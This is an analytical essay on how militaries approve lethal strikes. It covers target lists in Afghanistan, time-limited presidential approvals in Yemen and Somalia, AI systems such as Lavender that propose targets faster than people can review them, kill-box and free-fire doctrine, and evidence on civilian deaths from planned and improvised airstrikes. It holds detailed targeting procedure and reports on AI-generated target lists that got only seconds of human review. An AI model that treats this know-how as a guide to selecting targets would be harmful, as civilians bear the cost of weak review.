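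Adding a name to the target list took months of work on intercepted calls, informants' reports and photographs. A German nomination went from the regional command in northern Afghanistan to a headquarters near Potsdam, then to the defence ministry in Berlin, and finally to the coalition's top commander for approval. According to the later Der Spiegel account, the regional commander made the final decision. Germany nominated people only if they had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks. Its allies accepted weaker grounds, and for a while NATO's top commander in Europe wanted drug producers on the list without proof that their money reached the Taliban. A German general, Egon Ramms, called his order illegal, and NATO changed it to require an investigation of each case.

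A country couldn't control what others did with the names it nominated. Germany marked its candidates for capture only, but other coalition troops could shoot them if they ran. Qari Bashir, a Taliban commander whom Germany had nominated, died in November 2009 in an American-led operation that the Germans had declined to join.

Some entries were doubtful. Germany put forward two commanders in 2007, and both names came off before 2009 for lack of evidence. In December 2009 a man went to a small American base in Logar province and said that he was Mullah Matin, that his name was on the list, and that an enemy had denounced him in a quarrel over land. Der Spiegel found this account in a leaked military report, which doesn't establish whether he was telling the truth. People on a secret list can't see their files, so an error like the one he described will usually last until someone inside the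 system finds it.

Being on the list did not by itself authorize a particular strike. In October 2012, American staff asked for approval to kill Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. In the request they set further conditions, which were a signal linked to him, continuous video, visual identification within 24 hours of the strike, and a low probability of harm to others. Less than a week later, a drone fired at a man the crew had identified as Munib. Five days after that strike, NATO announced Munib's death but attributed it to a ground operation. The Intercept couldn't establish whether the man targeted by the drone was Munib.

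Months of work went into deciding whether Mullah Niaz Mohammed, target number 3,673, belonged on the list, but the final hunt for him took less than three hours. *Untargeted killing*, a Geographical Imaginations blog post that analyses the military's own report, reconstructs the morning of 7 February 2011. Intelligence placed him in a district of Helmand at 07:41. An operator made a positive identification at 10:03, and the helicopter fired a missile at 10:17. By then the crew had lost sight of him while turning. The missile killed a boy and wounded his father. The work done to put Mohammed on the list could not help the crew tell him from the other people on the ground.

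### Sixty days in Yemen and Somalia

Outside declared war zones, approval went up to the president. McNeal describes the process in Lawfare's *The Politics of Accountability for Targeted Killings*. Military and intelligence agencies recommended targets, the National Counterterrorism Center checked the recommendations against White House standards, and senior officials then discussed them with top government lawyers present. An objection from one of those lawyers would almost certainly stall the case. McNeal thinks few plainly illegal proposals reached the president, so the remaining decisions were judgement calls.

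In October 2015, The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* published slides from a 2013 Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia. They show that President Obama approved each person but not each strike. His approval gave Joint Special Operations Command, a secretive military raiding force, 60 days to act. Its task force needed agreement for each strike from the regional command, the American ambassador, the CIA station chief and, at least on paper, the local government. Any one of them could stop it by refusing. According to the study, the task force also needed near certainty that the target was present, based on two kinds of intelligence and no contradictory evidence. At the end of June 2012, 16 people in Yemen and four in Somalia were approved targets.

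According to The Week's *The 5 biggest takeaways from leaked documents about America's drone war*, Obama took 58 days on average to sign off on a target. By the last day of the 60-day window that followed, the case staff had put forward was 118 days old on average, except for anything they had learned since.

Once the 60-day window closed, analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning, according to a former senior special operations officer who spoke to The Intercept, which added that this could create pressure to shoot while the approval lasted. This is plausible. If a new approval also takes 58 days and nobody starts on it early, the task force may strike during 60 days out of every 118. A commander with a mediocre view of the target on day 59 must choose between a doubtful shot and two months without permission to strike. Staff could remove most of the pressure by preparing the renewal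 before the deadline, though such a routine renewal might get little thought.

Critics objected that 60 days was far too long. The Obama administration described its targets as "continuing, imminent" threats. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, pointed out that the government had never publicly defined imminence, and Hina Shamsi, one of its lawyers, told The Intercept that approval over months implies that a person is always targetable, whatever he is doing. Whether 60 days is too long depends largely on the reason for the approval. Someone who regularly plans attacks may well be as dangerous in week eight as in week one, but a prediction that he is about to act can't stay true for two months, even if a president accepted it at the start.

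### What an expiry date changes

Expiry dates matter because files on a long target list often get no attention. An approval with an expiry date lapses unless somebody makes the case for it again, while one without a date stands until somebody notices a problem and tells the right office.

| Approval or finding | How long it lasts | What happens then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice match on a phone call in Afghanistan | 24 hours | It no longer counts as positive identification |
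| Presidential approval of a person in Yemen or Somalia | 60 days | Analysts rebuild the case |
| Target on a US joint list | Until its intelligence is older than the command's limit | It comes off, and reviewers should pass it again before it returns |
| Target list in a standing war plan | Up to 3 years between reviews | Staff update the list or delete it |
| Exact aiming point on a target | 5 years, as a recommendation | Analysts confirm, replace or delete it |
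| Place on the no-strike list | No expiry date | It stays until someone shows that it has lost protection |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff let each command set the age limit for intelligence, which makes sense because information about a house can go out of date much faster than information about a bridge. But it also means that the safeguard can be very weak. Until the intelligence reaches that limit, the Joint Chiefs want targets monitored continually, but they tell commands to repeat the vetting only if the target's function changes significantly, so someone has to notice the change first.

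The voice match expired soonest, and probably should have expired sooner. According to Der Spiegel, if a suspect gave his name once during an intercepted call, the voice match was enough for an airstrike for the next 24 hours. But the match showed who had held the phone during the call, and a phone can change hands in a minute.

Entries on the no-strike list rightly have no expiry date. If protection expired, a hospital would become easier to attack because a clerk had forgotten to renew its entry. Der Spiegel mentions no expiry date for names on the Afghan list either, but there the lack of one worked against the people named. Even a target's death takes time to reach the records. In the Joint Chiefs' sample entry, staff remove a man from a list eight weeks after he died.

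An expiry date also limits only the age of the information. If nothing visible from above has changed, an analyst can meet the limit by adding a new photograph of the depot and keeping the old label.

### Hundreds of targets a day

All these checks take staff time, and software can now propose targets much faster than people can check them. Before the 2023 war in Gaza, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year there and that an AI system produced 100 in one day. At that rate, the same reviewers would have 730 times as many targets to check in a year.

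In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Sources told the magazine that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have caught very few of them.

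The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. A program that combines sources and produces a score could fit both descriptions, so the real disagreement is over whether analysts did examine each target independently. The officer said he handled dozens of names a day. If that means 50, he spent less than 17 minutes on all of them, or about 20 seconds each, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed nearly ten minutes each. Unless he had a great deal of other work, he had time to examine each name for longer.

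The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Palantir's Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran. American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. US Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. A former senior official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip that vetting for the opening strikes. Asked about flaws in the target database it runs, the Defense Intelligence Agency said its analysts carry out thorough analysis.

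The Decoder gives no review time for these targets, so the table gives an estimate of the minutes per target at a single agency. Each estimate is the number of reviewers times the minutes each works, divided by the number of targets. The batch of 20 targets and the deadlines come from the Joint Chiefs, but all the staffing figures are assumed.

| Case | Targets | Reviewers (assumed) | Hours each spends (assumed) | Minutes per target |
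| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine vetting, ten working days | 20 | 1 | 40 | 120 |
| Urgent vetting, 48 hours | 20 | 1 | 16 | 48 |
| 1,000 targets in one day | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

Each agency would need 167 analysts on twelve-hour shifts to spend two hours on each of the 1,000 targets within the day. Seven minutes is enough time to compare an image with a label, but probably not to find out who used the building last year.

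The calculation may be unfair to the Americans. If the software mostly ranked targets that staff had approved in peacetime, reviewers had already spent hours on them in addition to the seven minutes, which is the advance work Ekelhof recommends. The concern would then be the age of the approvals, because a command that opens a war with 1,000 old files has to recheck them all at once, when its analysts are busiest.

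Reviewers also needn't spend the same time on every target. Ten analysts working twelve hours have 7,200 minutes. If 800 of the targets are obvious, such as runways and missile silos, and take two minutes each, 28 minutes remain for each of the other 200. Using software to sort targets this way is sensible, provided the sorting is right. The school at Minab was on file as a naval facility, so it would probably have been sorted with the obvious targets.

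## What does a kill box permit?

An approved target list suits targets that stay in place while reviewers study them. Tank columns and mobile launchers move, so a force that wants to attack them from the air often marks out the ground they will probably cross and lets crews hunt for them there. American forces do this with a kill box. It mainly lets crews attack without first asking certain people for approval, a much narrower permission than the name might suggest, since crews may not destroy just anything inside.

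### Setting one up

In an invented case, an army corps is advancing and enemy tanks are gathering 40 kilometres ahead of it. The land commander is responsible for that ground and has drawn a "fire support coordination line" beyond it. On the near side of the line, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the land commander normally approves each air strike in near real time. That works for five strikes a day but probably not for two hundred, so the commander sets up a kill box over the area where the tanks are.

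The staff first consult the headquarters above, below and beside them, because other units' artillery, helicopters and reconnaissance teams may be using the same area. They then draw the box, usually from cells of the Global Area Reference System, a worldwide grid that the US secretary of defense ordered in 2006. The largest cells measure 30 minutes of arc on each side, and staff can divide them into 15-minute quadrants and 5-minute "keypads". Near Baghdad, a keypad is about 9.3 by 7.7 kilometres, or 72 square kilometres. A box can also follow a river or form a circle around a point. It also covers the airspace above, to keep other aircraft out.

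The staff then publish the box in the airspace control order, which tells every unit who is using which airspace and when. Fillman and DeFore (2022) report in *Kill Box Update 2022* that headquarters may have updated this order up to 12 times a day at the start of past large wars. They think it is very difficult to make everyone aware of a box that isn't on the order.

Fly and Wire's *Kill Boxes Part III Planning and Terminology* (2025), a guide for flight-simulator players, defines the terms for a kill box's status. A box is "on order" when staff have planned it but set no start time, perhaps because nobody knows when tanks will arrive. Once established, it is open until someone closes or cancels it, so permission continues by default, although the published details include a start time and a duration.

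*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes two types of kill box, blue and purple. In a blue box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination. In a purple box, artillery may fire as well, and the staff keep shells and aircraft apart, usually by height. For example, they might keep aircraft above 4,000 metres and shells below 3,500. They might instead give each its own half of the box or its own half hour.

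Friendly ground troops should stay out of an open box. If a reconnaissance team has to be inside, the staff either close the box or draw a no-fire area around the team, and the no-fire area overrides the box.

### What the crew still has to settle

Inside the box, the crew no longer needs the land commander's agreement to each attack. It also doesn't need a terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs and clears strikes close to friendly troops. The remaining questions fall to different people at different times:

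| Question | Who answers it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May aircraft attack ground targets here without asking? | The commander who sets up the box | Before it opens |
| Are our own troops inside? | That commander's staff | Before it opens, and again if troops move |
| Will shells cross the aircraft's path? | The same staff | Before it opens |
| Which kinds of target matter most? | The commander, in priorities given to the air force | Before the mission, with changes possible |
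| Is that vehicle an enemy tank? | The crew | On the spot |
| Do the rules of engagement and the law of war allow this attack? | The crew, within orders it already has | On the spot |
| Who else is close enough to be hurt? | The crew | On the spot |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and give nearly the same warning about three similar measures. They also call the box "a measure, not a mission". It does not approve an attack on a particular tank or on tanks in general. The crew's orders and the rules of engagement approve types of target, and the box marks where the crew can attack them without calling for further clearance.

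The crew still makes the positive identification, but commanders decide in advance what counts as one. Their instructions for each type of aircraft and mission may allow visual identification, an electronic signal or some other method. So two crews over the same box on different days might need different evidence before they fire, even if the box has not changed.

A kill box is somewhat more than traffic control, though its defenders tend to see it as little else. When the land commander clears each strike in near real time, that clearance also revalidates the mission, because the commander or staff can refuse if something has changed. An open box removes this second check. The Joint Chiefs note that a single aircrew sometimes holds the authority to engage, and in an open box that crew may be the only people who consider the target.

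Sources disagree about how much authority comes with a kill box. According to Fandom's *Kill box*, a wiki entry that cites the 2005 manual, setting up a box automatically grants authority to engage. The Joint Chiefs instead place that authority with the commander of the whole force, who may delegate it and who sets the conditions through the rules of engagement. Their account is the better guide because it explains why a crew over an open box may have a target it still isn't allowed to hit.

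Putting a hospital on the no-strike list doesn't automatically mark it on the map a crew uses. Staff have to go through the list and draw a no-fire area or a similar restriction for each site, and the Joint Chiefs warn that civilians may die if they don't. If a kill box is drawn in a hurry over a town, the safety of protected sites inside it therefore depends on how complete the list is and whether staff had time to check it.

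### From a map grid to a fire order

In the late 1970s, planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids they called kill boxes to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. Kill boxes were first tested on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991. Neuenswander and colleagues describe boxes about 30 nautical miles long, used beyond the coordination line mainly to keep aircraft out of each other's way. (They print the size as 30 degrees, a slip for 30 minutes of arc, since 30 degrees of latitude is 1,800 nautical miles.) Air & Space Forces Magazine uses the name for a 15-mile square, with four to each 30-mile block. Most of the Iraqi army was in nine of those blocks, or 36 of the smaller boxes.

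Pilots soon found that the grid wasn't enough. On 3 February 1991 an F-16 wing asked for an aircraft to stay over the Iraqi rear units, check the targets on the daily order and find new ones if necessary. The air force responded with "killer scouts", F-16 pilots who passed on target information and directed the aircraft assigned to particular boxes. Some already had experience of guiding strikes or supporting ground troops. In effect, the air force had approved an area in advance and then put a person back in to recheck the targets.

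American forces used the same 30-mile grid over Kosovo and in the first operations in Afghanistan. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the air command for the Middle East labelled every square in the theatre a kill box and divided each into nine squares of 10 nautical miles. Aircraft could attack in an "open" box, and the army then kept its shells below an agreed height. Any activity could take place in a box that wasn't open. Neuenswander and colleagues give the example of a controller who sends a plane to a kill box to refuel. Commands also used colours differently, and in the Middle East a green kill box marked ground where friendly troops were, as a warning not to attack.

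Officers who reviewed the war wanted to separate these meanings. They recommended sending an aircraft to a kill box only if it was meant to kill something, and using a plain reference grid otherwise. Some thought the term "too barbaric", but the working groups kept it. The first manual for all the services, published in June 2005, made the kill box a measure for coordinating fire, with the blue and purple types. Korea kept its own system, in which colours stood for layers of altitude.

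The 2005 manual relied on the military's planning software adopting the new box, which never happened, and nobody recognised the problem for 15 years. A Pentagon agency created a code for the box, KILLBX, but the system that produced the airspace control order stayed on an older data format. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual therefore contained instructions that staff couldn't carry out with their software, and units devised their own workarounds. Fillman and DeFore report that a review in 2020 found the problem and that a test in 2021 produced a version the old software could handle. Even then, every headquarters had to track by hand whether a box was open or closed.

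This is a serious weakness because the approval depends on everyone knowing its current status. It mostly endangers friendly troops, who rely on crews knowing that a box has closed. The services published the revised procedure in October 2022, in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment*, and restricted who may read it.

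### Zones in which presence was enough

American doctrine also has a "free-fire area", into which any weapon may fire without further coordination and aircraft may jettison unwanted bombs. The Joint Chiefs give the same warning against indiscriminate fire there. The name is uncomfortably close to that of the Vietnam War's free-fire zones, which worked differently in practice. US and South Vietnamese forces told residents to leave an area or moved them out. By many accounts, including those of veterans and Vietnamese civilians, soldiers then treated any unidentified person who remained as an enemy, and shot at people who moved after curfew without checking who they were.

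Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, shows how weak that inference could be. American troops removed about 6,000 people from the Iron Triangle, a guerrilla stronghold north of Saigon, to turn the area into such a zone. Bernard Rogers, a general who took part, wrote in *Cedar Falls–Junction City* (1974) that he flew over the area two days after the operation ended and saw many people on bicycles and on foot who appeared to him to be Viet Cong. Some probably were, but farmers who had come back for their rice or belongings would have looked much the same from a helicopter.

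The historian Guenter Lewy estimated in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that about a third, or around 220,000, of the people whom US and South Vietnamese forces counted as enemy dead were civilians. His estimate covers the whole war, so we can't tell from it how many civilians died in free-fire zones.

Presence in an evacuated area is some evidence that a person is a fighter, but its strength depends on how many civilians stay. Suppose 20,000 civilians and 500 fighters live in a district, and 95 percent of the civilians obey an order to leave. The 1,000 who remain because they are old, ill, afraid of the road or unaware of the order still outnumber the fighters two to one. If a soldier shoots at anyone he sees, about two in three of the people he targets will be civilians, and more if the fighters are better at hiding. Civilians who ignore a warning also keep their legal protection.

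Israeli soldiers have described similar zones in Gaza since 2023. Kubovich (2024), in Haaretz's *Israel Created 'Kill Zones' in Gaza*, reported that units treated the area around their positions as closed, without clear markings, and had orders to shoot people who entered, mainly adult men, even if unarmed. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, published similar testimony about a strip along the border in *The Perimeter* (2025). In December 2024 an officer told Haaretz that the army had announced killing more than 200 militants around the Netzarim corridor, which cuts across Gaza, but had confirmed only ten of them as known Hamas members. The others weren't necessarily civilians, since an army can rarely name every fighter it kills, but the gap is hard to explain if soldiers were identifying people before they fired.

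The Israeli military told Haaretz that its operations in the corridor followed structured procedures and orders approved by its most senior officers. It has said throughout the war that it follows international law and doesn't target civilians.

The dispute continued after the ceasefire of October 2025, when Israeli troops withdrew behind a "yellow line" inside Gaza. Israel Katz, the defence minister, announced that any attempt to cross the line would be met with fire. That same week, according to Gaza's civil defence agency, Israeli fire killed 11 members of the Abu Shaaban family in a vehicle that had crossed it. The military said that a suspicious vehicle had kept approaching its troops after warning shots and posed an imminent threat. Katz gave location as the reason to shoot, while the military cited the vehicle's conduct. If the military's account is accurate, soldiers judged this particular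 vehicle, though perhaps wrongly, whereas Katz's announcement did not require them to.

### Chamayou's objection

In a chapter of *A Theory of the Drone* (2015), the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou describes an open kill box as a temporary zone of slaughter cut out of ordinary space. He argues that planners can open one anywhere and shrink it to a house, a room and finally a single body. The battlefield then follows the hunted person around the world, and no place is clearly outside the war.

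His description of what happens inside an open box fits the zones in Vietnam and Gaza better than it fits the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs still require crews to identify targets and follow the rules of engagement and the law of war. His description has more support in practice. Between 2001 and 2003 the term was so loose that a crew could learn very little from it about its duties, and losing revalidation does reduce restraint. A warning in a manual also can't show how crews behave.

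Boxes have become smaller, from 30-minute squares to keypads that are 5 minutes across. But a keypad still covers 72 square kilometres, far more than one person occupies. There would be little point in shrinking boxes much further, because planners use them to let many aircraft make many attacks without asking permission for each one, and a strike on one man needs only one permission.

The worldwide hunt Chamayou describes resembles the 60-day approvals to target named people in Yemen and Somalia more than a kill box, which is drawn on ground a commander is already responsible for in an operation. His argument therefore works better as a criticism of approving individual targets where there is no battlefield. But he does identify a gap in the doctrine, since the public rules set no minimum size for a box and no limit on how often a commander may renew one.

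### A box around a weapon that searches

The same kind of boundary can limit an autonomous weapon. A commander draws an area, sets a time and launches a weapon that searches for its own targets inside, as the Harpy drone searches for radars. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires them to finish their engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions from an operator. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Whether such limits amount to human control is a separate dispute.

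With a searching weapon, no crew is there to answer the last three questions in the table above, so the same boundary no longer has the check that made it tolerable.

An invented example shows how much the boundary can do. A weapon with one warhead searches a box that contains three enemy launchers and 600 civilian trucks. Its software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes one truck in 200 for a launcher. If it examined every vehicle once, it would expect to pick out 2.85 launchers and 3 trucks, so the chance that its single attack hits a truck is about even. Now the commander halves the box, keeps all three launchers inside and leaves half the trucks out:

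| Search area | Trucks the weapon examines | Expected false alarms | Chance that the attack hits a truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full box | 600 | 3 | 51% |
| Half the box | 300 | 1.5 | 34% |
| Empty desert | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. A tighter boundary helps by exposing fewer civilians to the weapon, but only if the commander knows roughly where the civilians are.

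The boundary gives some protection to everyone outside it, as long as the weapon can determine its position accurately. Jamming of satellite navigation can undermine that, and blast and fragments can cross the boundary. Friendly troops are safer than civilians such as truck drivers because they receive the airspace control order, which civilians don't, and can keep out of the box. If 100 new trucks an hour drive into the full box, the weapon could examine 900 trucks in three hours, and the chance that it hits one rises to about 61 percent. On a main road, a commander might protect more people by cutting the search to twenty minutes than by halving the box.

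## Do planned strikes kill fewer civilians than improvised ones?

Every form of advance approval is based on the idea that people make better decisions about a strike when they have had time to think. The best-known evidence that this saves civilian lives is Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008), a study of airstrikes in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch interviewed American, NATO and Afghan officials and built a database of every reported airstrike from November 2005 to July 2008. It took the bombing data from the American air command's daily summaries, which were often vague, so it used the lowest number each one allowed. For deaths, it relied on the UN, hospitals, the press, Afghanistan's human rights commission and an office that tracked security for aid groups.

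| Period | Bombings that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Bombings that staff may have planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | 119 | 0 |

Both possibly planned cases are doubtful. Four civilians died in a house in December 2006, and the researchers couldn't establish whether staff had planned the strike. Seven died in a religious school in June 2007, but military sources suggested that a rocket fired from the ground had hit it. Even if both count as planned, they account for only 2 of the 47 bombings and 11 of the 556 deaths (about 2 percent).

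Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a chapter on bombing policy, links the lower civilian toll of planned strikes to the checks on them. Observers watched the site for hours or days to learn who came and went, specialists made a formal estimate of the likely civilian harm, and the pilot had to see the target and could call off the attack. Most of the civilian deaths came when ground troops met insurgents unexpectedly and called for aircraft. One of the few checks then was a quick estimate by the controller on the ground, often under fire. A senior US military lawyer told the researchers that American forces never bombed a compound when they knew civilians were inside, and that the problems came when they didn't know.

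On 4 March 2007, insurgents in Nijrab district fired a rocket at an American outpost and missed. Pilots saw two men with rifles go into a compound, and an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians. A military spokesman said the Americans hadn't known that civilians were there. According to a relative of the dead, American soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen women and children in it. If so, some American soldiers had information that the pilot needed. The outpost had shelled the place for an hour before the bombs fell, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

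### Fewer than one in a hundred

McNeal gives what looks like the strongest figure in favor of planning. Under US Central Command, which runs American wars in the Middle East and Afghanistan, he reports civilian casualties in less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the military's method for estimating harm. He attributes 70 percent of those cases to failure to identify the target, 22 percent to weapon malfunctions, and 8 percent to a commander's decision that the military gain was worth the expected deaths.

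It is hard to know how reliable these percentages are. McNeal lists the sources for his paper as a whole, but he doesn't say which of them the percentages come from, how many operations they cover or in which years. He also adds "assuming my statistics and description are accurate". Hardly anyone outside the military could count the operations that followed its own method, so the percentages very likely come from military records and have the same gaps.

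McNeal also describes a special operations task force in Afghanistan that noticed civilians were more likely to die when aircraft supporting ground troops hit compounds. Its commander restricted those strikes, the number of incidents fell dramatically, and the coalition later adopted the restriction everywhere. McNeal gives no numbers, but the comparison is of one force in one war before and after the change, so it is better evidence of cause than the 1 percent figure.

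Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied the same war and later criticised Talon Anvil's record to the Times. He wrote Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) for the Joint Staff after four years of work on incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. He found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, often because troops acting in self-defence saw a threat in ordinary behaviour, such as someone digging beside a road. From mid-2009 commanders issued clearer guidance, improved training and urged troops to wait when they could. Coalition forces then harmed fewer civilians, apparently without hindering the mission or suffering more casualties themselves. Many of those engagements were still improvised, so a force can evidently make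 improvised strikes safer without turning them into planned ones.

Lewis also cites an independent assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which judged the pre-planned attacks relatively effective at sparing civilians. Its main concern was quick strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities. Those strikes weren't meant to rescue troops under fire, so danger to soldiers doesn't explain the difference. But the leaders moved around in crowded places, and longer planning wouldn't necessarily have made the strikes safer for civilians.

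### Who gave the approval

Civilian deaths from American strikes in Iraq and Syria rose between 2015 and 2017, while commanders were letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes. An early step moved the decision about acceptable risk to civilians from the head of Central Command to the commander of the task force fighting the Islamic State, or his deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. This delegation may have contributed to the rise in deaths.

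According to The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency*, the Joint Staff's April 2018 review concluded that delegation was not a major factor in the increase and that there was clear written guidance for both planned and improvised strikes. Researchers at the National Defense University carried out the review for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Pentagon released a heavily redacted version in February 2019.

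This finding concerns the rank of the person who approves a strike, not how long anyone deliberates. A general near the fighting may study a strike for as long as one in Florida would. The finding does count against the argument that advance approval makes strikes safer by sending decisions to someone senior, but the review is weak evidence even on that point. Just Security, two of whose contributors had advised the reviewers on behalf of outside groups, cites a footnote in which the reviewers disclaim any attempt to explain why casualties rose. It's difficult to see how they could rule out one cause of the increase without trying to explain it.

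The reviewers also decided that the rules for identifying targets had "sufficient guidance and structure" and so didn't increase the risk to civilians, as quoted in Air Force Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates reports* (2019). Two members of the study group, including Lewis, dissented, objecting that the study relied on interviews and that soldiers who mistake a civilian for a fighter generally don't find out. Their objection seems right, because good written guidance isn't evidence that the people following it identified the right targets.

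### Planned strikes that went wrong

The dissenters got support from a New York Times investigation, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021). Khan used Freedom of Information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan and colleagues also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, they found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

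According to the military's records, misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of cases, and those cases accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Khan adds that misidentification happened "just as frequently" in strikes planned far in advance.

That is the most direct evidence against the Afghan pattern, but the sample is small. Seventeen percent of fewer than 100 sites is at most about 16 strikes, some planned and some improvised. The phrase is also ambiguous. If it means that half of the misidentified targets came from planned strikes, planned strikes would be much more dangerous per strike, since the overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign were improvised. If it means that the *rate* of misidentification was equal, planning didn't help with identification. Either reading counts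 against the idea that watching people for longer establishes who they are.

Three of the planned strikes went wrong in quite different ways:

- In Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, specialists reworked an attack on a car-bomb factory until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs, accepted no other prediction. The planners hadn't allowed for the explosives inside, or for the displaced families living in abandoned houses nearby. As many as 70 people died.
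- In Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, commanders had picked out two supposed headquarters earlier and then waited for allied ground troops to advance. The intelligence on each rested on a single report that was months old. Analysts had one minute of video of the first building and less than two of the second. At least ten civilians died in the strikes around the city.
- In Mosul, in January 2017, a pre-planned strike on a "foreign fighter headquarters" with no expected civilian casualties killed 16 people in three homes. Three buildings that the Islamic State did use, down the same street, were untouched.

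Tabqa shows that a strike can be planned early without being thought through carefully. The approval took months, but hardly anyone seems to have spent that time looking at the buildings. In Hawija the staff worked very hard on an estimate that lacked its two most important inputs. Lewis told Defense Daily that nobody had calibrated the formal method of estimating civilian harm against real-world results, which he blamed on the lack of a responsible office and dedicated money. Until somebody does, a forecast of zero deaths is mainly evidence that a strike passed the procedure.

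More time can also make analysts surer of a mistake. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a review of the credible files, describes a strike in Mosul in September 2015 that killed four civilians in two homes. Analysts had taken the site for a coordination centre, partly because they saw up to seven men outside and someone opening and closing a gate for cars. They saw no weapons, but according to the file this wasn't thought unusual because the Islamic State tended to hide them. An analyst who treats both weapons and their absence as consistent with the enemy won't learn much from another day of video. Still, the military's reviewers thought more footage might have shown women and household activity, which would have been harder to explain away.

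### Why the raw comparison misleads

The Afghan figures compare strikes that differ in many ways besides planning. Staff can plan an attack on a building that will still be there next week, and they can choose an hour when few people are about. Troops who call for aircraft in an ambush get whatever target the enemy has chosen, often a house in a village. In an invented war, suppose that planning makes no difference at all to how dangerous a given strike is:

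| Target | Chance that a strike kills civilians | Planned strikes | Improvised strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated building, no troops in danger | 1% | 900 | 200 |
| House in a village, troops under fire | 10% | 100 | 800 |
| Strikes that kill civilians | | 19 of 1,000 | 82 of 1,000 |

Planned strikes look more than four times safer purely because of where they fall. Human Rights Watch found the same problem in its own data. After NATO promised smaller bombs and more caution, civilian deaths from airstrikes fell to 49 in the last five months of 2007, even though the tonnage of bombs rose. The new rules may have helped, but Human Rights Watch thought a main reason was that the fighting had shifted to thinly populated mountains.

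Rules that protect civilians can make improvised strikes look worse. American and British planners said that troops under attack usually had orders to withdraw if they could, and mostly called for aircraft when their retreat was blocked. Improvised strikes were therefore mostly made in desperate situations, because troops in easier ones could withdraw. A commander may also lawfully accept more risk to civilians to save a trapped patrol than to destroy a warehouse, so a higher death rate in improvised strikes doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement.

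The bias doesn't always favour planning. A fighter who is shooting at friendly troops is easy to identify, whereas a planned strike on a suspected headquarters in a crowded district depends on how someone interprets the cars, gates and visitors there. This may be part of why the Times found so many failures among the planned strikes in Mosul and so few turned up in rural Afghanistan.

### Deaths that nobody counts

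All the rates above also depend on whether civilian deaths are detected. By January 2019 the coalition against the Islamic State had acknowledged killing 1,190 civilians in more than 32,000 strikes, or about 4 for every 100 strikes. For the same period, according to The Cipher Brief, the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 7,200 civilian deaths, or about 22 per 100 strikes. Neither total separates planned strikes from improvised ones.

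Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq, interviewing witnesses on the ground. One strike in five had killed a civilian, which GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That implies an official rate of about 0.6 percent for a campaign of mostly improvised strikes, much the same as McNeal's figure for planned ones. The wars and definitions differ, but the similarity suggests that a rate below 1 percent may reflect how militaries detect harm as much as the value of planning.

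McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, explain why the gap is so wide. Their team from RAND, a research institute, worked with the Center for Naval Analyses at the request of Congress, interviewed more than 80 people and examined casualty assessments, investigations and strike data. They concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially when a bomb brings down a building with people in it. Officials often judged reports not credible without consulting enough outside sources, and in practice demanded more proof than their stated standard required. The researchers also cite the 2018 review, which found that outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

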